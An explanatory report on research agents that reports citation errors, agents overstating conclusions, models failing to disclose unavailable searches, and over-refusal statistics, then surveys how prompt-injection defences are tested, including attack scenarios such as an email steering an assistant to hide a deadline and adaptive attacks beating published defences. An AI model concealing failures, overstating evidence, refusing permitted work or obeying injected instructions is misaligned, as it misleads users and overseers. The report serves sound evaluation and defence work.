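The simplest test of a citation is whether the page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked more than 23,000 web addresses from ten systems, mostly models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses neither worked nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they probably never existed. The rate was 4.8% for models with ordinary search and 10.7% for the two research agents combined, with 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

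A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. They split each answer into statements and made two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources the answer cited for each statement. The other recorded which sources supported each statement, based on GPT-5's reading of them.

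By comparing the grids, they found that 40% to 80% of a system's citations were accurate. Among the relevant statements, 12.5% of those from GPT-5's deep research mode and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's were not supported by any listed source. On debate questions, the research systems presented only one side in 55% to 95% of answers.

These figures are approximate. GPT-5's judgements correlated only moderately with people's (0.62, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of sources they could not open, which may have made some supported statements look unsupported.

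*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 14 newer models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time. The method may score some reports too low, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

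Some of these errors are small and easy to miss in a quick reading. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, describes a report that said a UK investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024. The government page the report cited gave the date as 3 November. The paper also states that 10% to 20% of claims in such reports cannot be verified from their citations.

An uncited claim may still have a source among the pages the agent retrieved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that pages the agent had retrieved but not cited supported 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Claims that no retrieved page supported were the least accurate.

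A conclusion can also go further than its evidence when each citation is relevant. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. One report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the evidence showed only that the technique could reduce the problem. To measure smoothing, one agent searches the report's cited documents for passages that support a conclusion, and another searches for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge model then rates how faithfully the conclusion reflects both sets of passages.

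Across four sets of questions, the judge flagged material overstatement in 25% to 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of a sample of these flags. Still, every system tested, including current models, overstated some conclusions.

All these audits check whether a report matches its sources, not whether its claims are true. If an agent accurately reports the invented laboratory test from the planted review, its citation passes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain, from the claim and its citation to the passage and the reliability of the source. A good citation score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist false pages.

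### What reduced citation errors

Invented links are the easiest error to fix, because software can test whether a page exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check each address and let them correct their answers. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Instead of relying on the model, developers can have software remove dead links before the user sees the report.

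Checking the content requires knowing where errors begin. Research systems often divide the work among several agents, so a fact may pass from a searcher to a note-taker to an orchestrator, which writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. In those systems, cited sources supported only 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed citations.

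In the best of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Most of these involved missing or incomplete citations, and about three in ten were unsupported claims. Excerpts copied from a single page were wrong or misleading 3.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the note-takers' summaries. The weakest system used a small model throughout and often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

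Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts instead of notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%, though the exact gain is uncertain because the standard errors were three to four percentage points. Neither change noticeably reduced report quality.

Many agents do not open the pages they cite, so they miss details that would correct their mistakes. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied almost entirely on short search excerpts. The researchers tested whether giving the models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both would reduce overstatement. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

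| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The combination removed more than half of the overstated conclusions from both models. The reports became longer, but their main findings often stayed the same, with the missing conditions added.

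More searching can instead make citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to keep apart facts from so many sources. Together, the two studies support reading a modest number of pages in full rather than collecting excerpts from hundreds.

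Reading full pages also exposes an agent to more planted text than reading search excerpts does, so an agent that opens every source it cites still needs the access limits and address checks that protect other web agents.

### When search fails and the report does not mention it

OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. A model failed if its final message did not mention this problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%.

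In the dehumidifier task, a model that failed this way might fill the report with prices and products from its training data, which could be years old.

OpenAI ran the test without the developer instructions that its products use to discourage such deception, so the 77.8% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT users would encounter it. When Astra launched, OpenAI described the gap between the two models as tenfold, but it later updated the test. Astra's rate rose slightly, to between 2.5% and 3.3%, when OpenAI gave it a time limit instead of a reasoning limit. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times lower than its predecessor's, so OpenAI's most capable model was not the only one to improve.

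Developers do not have to rely on the model to disclose failed searches, because the agent's software can detect whether each search returned results and add a notice to the report when none did. The software can also list which cited pages the agent opened and which appeared only as search excerpts.

### Requests for a private person's details

OpenAI found that deep research correctly answered 86% of the questions in a test about people, compared with 55% for its earlier o1 model. Such accuracy also helps someone build a profile of a private person. The remaining errors can cause harm too, for example if an agent attributes one person's criminal record to another with the same name.

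OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when it is available online. For deep research, it updated this policy, created new training examples and added a blocklist outside the model. It also monitored use after launch, which matters because someone can spread a search for personal details over several innocent-looking requests.

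OpenAI tested these safeguards on 55 prompts written by hand and 200 synthetic ones. A perfect score was 1.0.

| Prompts | Launched version | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|
| 55 written by hand | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 200 synthetic | 0.98 | 0.78 |

OpenAI does not say exactly what it removed from the "rails free" version, so the table does not show how much the training and the blocklist each contributed. If each prompt was worth one point, the launched version failed about two of the first set and four of the second. The test is too small to show how well the safeguards would work against someone determined to find a particular person, especially someone who rewords the request after each refusal.

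### Dangerous guidance from public pages

A research agent can also combine harmless pages into dangerous guidance, and scanning each page separately would not catch this. Before OpenAI launched its deep research agent, an outside tester used it to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

OpenAI trained deep research to refuse requests for harmful content. It also used a blocklist, classifiers and filters on the model's output, and monitoring. The model responded safely to 97% of standard test prompts (slightly below o1's 99%), 89% of a harder set, and 50% of the most difficult examples from tests of another model, o3-mini. OpenAI chose those last examples because o3-mini had failed on them, so they are much harder than normal use, but they show that determined users could get past the training.

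In its newer tests, OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra's actions were safe as well as its final answer, since an agent may contact someone or order materials before it writes anything. Other tests used conversations in which no single message revealed a harmful purpose but the conversation as a whole did. OpenAI has added a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

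### Refusals and legitimate research

Journalists and researchers sometimes need the same information as people who intend harm. An academic studying extremist recruitment might ask for the communication channels that OpenAI's tester found. A reporter might investigate whether a minister's brother owns a company that won government contracts. The agent usually cannot verify who is asking, and if it accepted any claim to be a journalist, people who intend harm could get the information by lying.

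Refusing whole topics would block much of this work. In a test of excessive refusal, deep research responded appropriately to 86% of the harmless prompts, up from 79% for o1, but it still failed on about one in seven. The prompts concerned safety topics, where mistaken refusals are most likely, so they should be less common for ordinary questions.

Stronger safeguards do not always mean more refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. In biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more harmless requests (2.2%, up from 1.1%). That small trade-off seems reasonable when the worst outcome is a biological weapon, but it would be harder to justify for questions about company ownership.

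When a request involves personal information, the agent can often withhold particular details instead of refusing the whole request. It could use company registers and contract records to answer the reporter's question about the minister's brother, but leave out his home address and his children's school. This would inconvenience a reporter who needs to visit him. A reporter or a stalker could still look for the address elsewhere, so withholding it mainly prevents the agent from doing the tedious work of finding and combining the details for them.

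The agent should tell the user what kind of information it left out. Otherwise, a reporter might assume that no court case exists when the agent found one and withheld it.

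## Testing whether a defence works

A security test's result depends on which attacks and tasks the tester chose, so the same defence can look nearly perfect in one test and useless in another. A good test uses tasks and attacks like those the agent will meet in practice. It also measures the defence's drawbacks for the user.

### Deciding what the attacker controls and wants

Before testing the dehumidifier agent, a developer might define the attacker as a seller who can post reviews on a shop's site but cannot change anything else there. The seller wants the agent to order his machine without the user's approval.

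*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) argues that many earlier tests gave the attacker too much control. For example, someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's card details without hijacking an agent. The paper also objects to trivial goals, such as making the agent print a set phrase, which was the goal in some of OpenAI's deep research tests. An agent that prints the phrase might still refuse to delete a project or send a phishing message, or might fail partway through the task.

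Some attackers only want the agent to fail. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), the attacker writes a web page and tries to stop the agent from completing the user's task. A seller could profit if the agent gave up on a competitor's product. A test that counts only unauthorised orders would miss such an attack, so the developer should also record how many tasks the agent completes under attack.

The developer also has to decide how far an attack must get before it counts as a success. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* separately records whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in form. Recording all three shows where a defence stops an attack.

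### Running the agent with and without each safeguard

Test tasks should come from the agent's real work, and some should require it to follow instructions on a web page, because a safeguard that blocked every such instruction would do well in a test containing only attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks.

The developer then runs the same tasks under four conditions.

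| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | How many tasks the agent normally completes | How many tasks the safeguard disrupts, and how often it raises a false alarm |
| Attack | How well the model resists on its own | How much risk remains |

If the agent has several safeguards, the developer should test each one separately and then all of them together. Otherwise nobody can tell which one helped, as happened with Anthropic's first tests of its Chrome extension.

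A safeguard that stops slightly fewer attacks can still be the better choice if it raises far fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares two sets of safeguards in a browser test with 389 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in one scenario with the old set and three with the new one, a difference small enough to be chance. In real use, the new set raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms as the old one.

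The developer should repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards. Even changing a setting can affect how often attacks succeed. In a test by Gray Swan with 19 scenarios and 100 attempts at each, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 14.8% of cases without extended thinking, a setting that gives the model more time to reason, and in 21.7% with it. Extended thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant. Anthropic could not explain the reversal and did not see it in its other injection tests.

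### AgentDojo and WASP

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that researchers used to test CaMeL and FIDES, established much of this method. It paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same simulated environment. The office environment, for example, had 40 tasks and six attacker goals, which made 240 cases, and the four environments together had 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at more than 900.

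Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary software to check whether each attack succeeded, for example by looking for a sent email or a bank transfer. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. They measured how many tasks the agent completed without an attack, how many it completed correctly under attack, and how often the attack succeeded.

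In 2024, the best agents completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against them in less than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector lowered this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

WASP (Evtimov et al., 2025) measured how often web agents begin to follow an attacker's instructions and how often they achieve the attacker's goal. The tests used a working copy of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum from VisualWebArena, an existing test environment, and the attacker could only write posts and comments. Depending on the model and set-up, agents began to follow the instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the goal in only 0% to 17%. Much of the apparent safety came from the agents' lack of skill, and that protection disappears as models improve.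 A developer who reports only completed attacks may therefore overestimate how secure an agent is.

### Static benchmarks and adaptive attackers

A static benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks. It takes few resources to run, and because every version of an agent faces the same attacks, it is useful for checking whether an update has made the agent worse at resisting them. But a developer can tune a defence to those attacks, deliberately or not, and a real attacker will try others. An adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack to get around it.

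Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo, but several later papers tested their defences only against the attacks that came with it. This can be misleading. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

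The testers developed those attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so the 81% does not come from tailoring attacks to the tasks used to measure it. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments.

An average success rate can also hide the most serious risks. CAISI tested five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. Running a malicious program was among the more successful attacks and among the most dangerous. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each goal separately and considering how much harm each would do.

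Adaptive attacks also defeat defences built for web agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback from it. The agents took the harmful action about 92% of the time, averaged over 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker could display a pop-up and controlled the page behind it, which someone who can only post a review could not do.

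### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack came with the benchmark. The adaptive attacker was an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

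| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
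| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack but failed against most adaptive ones. PIGuard resisted best, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Training a model to resist injections worked no better than filtering. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%.

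A model can have a zero attack success rate on a static benchmark and still be vulnerable, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. The fixed attack never worked on that model, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

How much a defence impairs an agent's performance also depends on the model. Spotlighting did not reduce the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but it reduced the share for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 57% to 39%.

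Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them could work on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, which is close to the search's rate.

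These results are a strong reason to disregard a low attack success rate that comes only from a static benchmark, but they do not show that the defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues think that classifiers can still block crude or opportunistic attacks, which are most of the attacks researchers have found on the public web. Their attackers also had ample computing power and could see a classifier's confidence score when attacking it, whereas most real attackers would have less computing power and information.

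The results also don't apply to designs such as CaMeL, which separate planning from reading. Nasr and colleagues left these out because, in most of their scenarios, such an agent would settle its plan before it read the attack, so the attack would certainly fail. A fair test of CaMeL needs tasks in which the plan depends on what the agent reads, such as ordering from whichever shop is cheapest.

### The Gray Swan competition

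A public competition gives a tester many adaptive attackers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with support from AI companies and the UK and US governments. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

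Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the user would also not notice it, because people usually read only an agent's final reply and not its log. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the reply concealed it. Seven scenarios used only the software check.

Requiring the agent's reply to conceal the attack lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its overall success rate was 8.5% because many of its replies revealed the attack. An agent that sends a private file to a stranger and then tells the user has still leaked the file. The competition's rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates from tests that count every harmful action.

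In other respects, the rules favoured the attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, although they did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers also turned off the vendors' filters and, for most models, extended reasoning, so the results apply to the models rather than to the products built on them.

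To create a reusable benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates and sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They replayed these 2,679 attacks on all the models. Some attacks failed on replay even against the model on which they had originally succeeded, which suggests that testers should run each attack more than once.

A model's score on this set depends partly on which models the attacks had already worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the set came from attacks on less resistant models, so a strong model can score well because the set contains few of the kind most likely to work on it.

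The collected attacks are a static benchmark and will go out of date. Gray Swan plans further rounds with new scenarios and models. It has kept most of the attacks private but has given each company the ones that targeted its models. If a company trains on those attacks, its later scores on them will be weak evidence of its models' security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes competitions as especially useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks.

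### How repeated attempts change the rate

Attacks on Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the competition, at 0.5% of attempts. But participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. The second figure matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly, for example by sending a hundred emails.

If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

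1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here, 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real results can differ greatly from this formula. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer with extended thinking and no added safeguards, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt. The formula predicts 79% after eight attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200.

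The likely explanation is that some goals were much harder to achieve than others. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that it had only 14 goals and the attacker achieved 11. Suppose each attempt had a 22.7% chance of success for 11 of the goals and no chance for the other three. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have achieved all 11 easier goals and none of the others, for a success rate of 78.6%.

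The formula therefore has to be applied to each goal separately before averaging, because putting the average rate into it overstates the result whenever goals differ in difficulty. If the attacker learns from failures, the formula understates the result, since later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Testers should measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

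A safeguard can also look less effective when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's safeguards almost halved the attacker's success rate on a single attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%. After 200 attempts, they lowered it only from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would mean the attacker achieved eight goals instead of 11. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test used a simplified scenario and an attacker optimised against Claude.

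### What a result of zero can show

If none of *n* independent attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 trials without a success, it could still be as high as 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

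Some published results of zero successful attacks are weak evidence that a defence works. In OpenAI's 2025 test of deep research, none of the 35 image attacks that promoted a website succeeded with the safeguards in place. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 8.6%. This is higher than the 5.4% OpenAI measured before adding the safeguards, so the result alone cannot show that they helped against this kind of attack.

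The trials also have to be independent. Running one attack 300 times shows how reliably the agent resists that attack, but not how it would respond to 300 different ones.

Even many independent trials don't show how well a defence handles kinds of attack that the test left out. The rule assumes that future attacks and those in the test are drawn at random from the same collection, but a real attacker looks for whatever the tester missed.

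With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in an earlier version of Anthropic's computer-use test. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Running more trials with the old attacker would have lowered the upper bound on that attacker's success rate without revealing this weakness.

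### Questions to ask about a reported rate

- What could the attacker control and see, and could the attacker adapt to this defence?
- Had the developer used the same attacks, or similar ones, to train or tune the defence?
- Is the rate a share of attempts or of scenarios, and how many attempts did the attacker have at each scenario?
- What counted as a success, and did software, a person or another model check it?
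- How many different scenarios and attacker goals were there, and which goals succeeded?
- Which model, settings and safeguards did the test use, and has the developer changed any of them since?
- How many ordinary tasks did the defence disrupt, and how often did it raise a false alarm?

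## What published tests of current agents show

Published attack success rates for 2026 models range from zero to more than 60%, and the same model can appear near both ends. The rates depend on the test as well as the model. Some tests measure success per attempt and others per scenario, some include the safeguards around the model, and some use attacks that were not designed for the model under test.

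### Anthropic's browser test

For the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested several models in Claude Cowork, a product in which Claude can use a browser. Professional testers supplied attacks for 129 test environments, and the agent saw each attack in a page's text or in a screenshot. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, so the results do not depend on whether it opens a page that contains one. The attacker had ten attempts per environment, and software checked whether each attempt worked.

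The safeguarded runs used auto mode, which has two layers. Probes inspect what tools return, such as the text of a page, and flag anything resembling a planted instruction. A classifier then blocks dangerous actions. The table shows results with extended thinking on. Mythos 5 is a more capable model that Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
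|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

VentureBeat reported in June that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. That was the rate per attempt. With ten attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in 63% of the scenarios. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8's rate per attempt fell to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

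Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, or about 48 times. All of these successes came in the same 11 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 43% of the time. Every attempt failed in the other 118 scenarios.

Opus 5's result of zero vulnerable scenarios is stronger evidence that auto mode works than that the model itself resists hijacking, because auto mode also reduced Mythos 5's vulnerable scenarios from 71 to zero. Without auto mode, Mythos 5 was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8. By the rule of three, a result of 0 out of 129 is still compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

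In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that testers first developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that it then applied them to newer models. The July test probably used the same attacks, in which case nobody had adapted them to Opus 5, and probably not to auto mode either. Earlier Anthropic system cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the company was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the model.

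Anthropic's July browser test results leave out one common configuration, the probes without the action classifier. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards, but people who leave auto mode off don't have the classifier. The attack success rate for those users presumably lies between the two sets of results, which for Opus 4.8 is a very wide range.

### The same models on other tasks

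A model that resists attacks in a browser may not resist them elsewhere. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. According to Anthropic, the attacker succeeded at least once in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5. Sonnet 5, the most resistant model in the browser test, was vulnerable in four scenarios.

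The probes helped much less here than auto mode did in the browser. They lowered the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. The effect may have been small because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, or because the probes ran without the classifier that blocks actions.

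Extended thinking raised the success rate per attempt of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a model will be more or less secure just from knowing that it thinks before it acts.

The September card describes a case in which a safeguard against one danger made an agent more exposed to another. Fable 5.1 is the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. When triggered, these safeguards can pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer instead. In Gray Swan's coding test, the hacking safeguard sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

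Anthropic says it is working on how these classifiers interact. The probes reduced the rate from 9.26% to 2.05%. Opus 5's rate in the coding test also rose, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, most likely because 57% of its requests now went to Opus 4.8. Agents that browse or use other tools should be less affected, since fewer than 10% of Fable 5.1's runs outside coding fell back to the older model in a separate Gray Swan test. Still, anyone who assesses an agent should find out which model actually reads the page.

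The same card corrects an error Gray Swan found in some earlier runs, which were labelled "without thinking" but had used thinking because a default setting had changed. The error affected Gray Swan's tests of the Claude 5 models, so this report gives the figures with thinking on for those tests.

### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the summary of the model's system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

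None of the reported injection results got noticeably worse, so the headline scores evidently don't capture this weakness. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards also refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the agent tests. This is separate from injection because the request comes from the user. Both findings are reasons for a developer to repeat its own tests before replacing Opus 5.

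Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as their predecessors were. Their system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1's scores are not a substitute for those results, because both the model and its safeguards may have changed, and the coding test showed how much the safeguards alone can matter.

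### Gray Swan scores within 15 attempts

Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its public competitions into a benchmark, then replays them against models that were not in those competitions. It selects attacks that worked on several models, in scenarios that involve coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. Each attack is designed to cause serious harm, such as data theft, deletion or an unauthorised payment.

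The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results from three versions of the benchmark.

| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July) | 1,804 attacks (Anthropic, September) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
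| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | – |

In the July column, results differ widely between developers. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, although they had done slightly better against OpenAI's own automated attacker.

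Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different columns, so they do not show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. A model's rate depends on the attacks used. Sol's was 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on another, and Opus 5's more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.8%, when Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. No single conversion factor fits both changes, because new attacks do not affect every model equally.

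The test conditions also changed. In July, Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards. By September, Anthropic required the safeguards against misuse to stay on, so some requests went to Opus 4.8. This seems to have made little difference on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs where Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, and in four of 5,471 runs where Fable 5.1 answered itself. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had protections that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI says only that the Astra version in its test had safeguards enabled.

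Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Astra's 8.5% is more defensible, but still rough. The two sets are almost the same size, and both combine attacks from the first and second quarters of 2026. Most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53% on Anthropic's set, and Sol's 27.0% on OpenAI's set falls within that range. Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant than Astra, but these figures can't show by how much.

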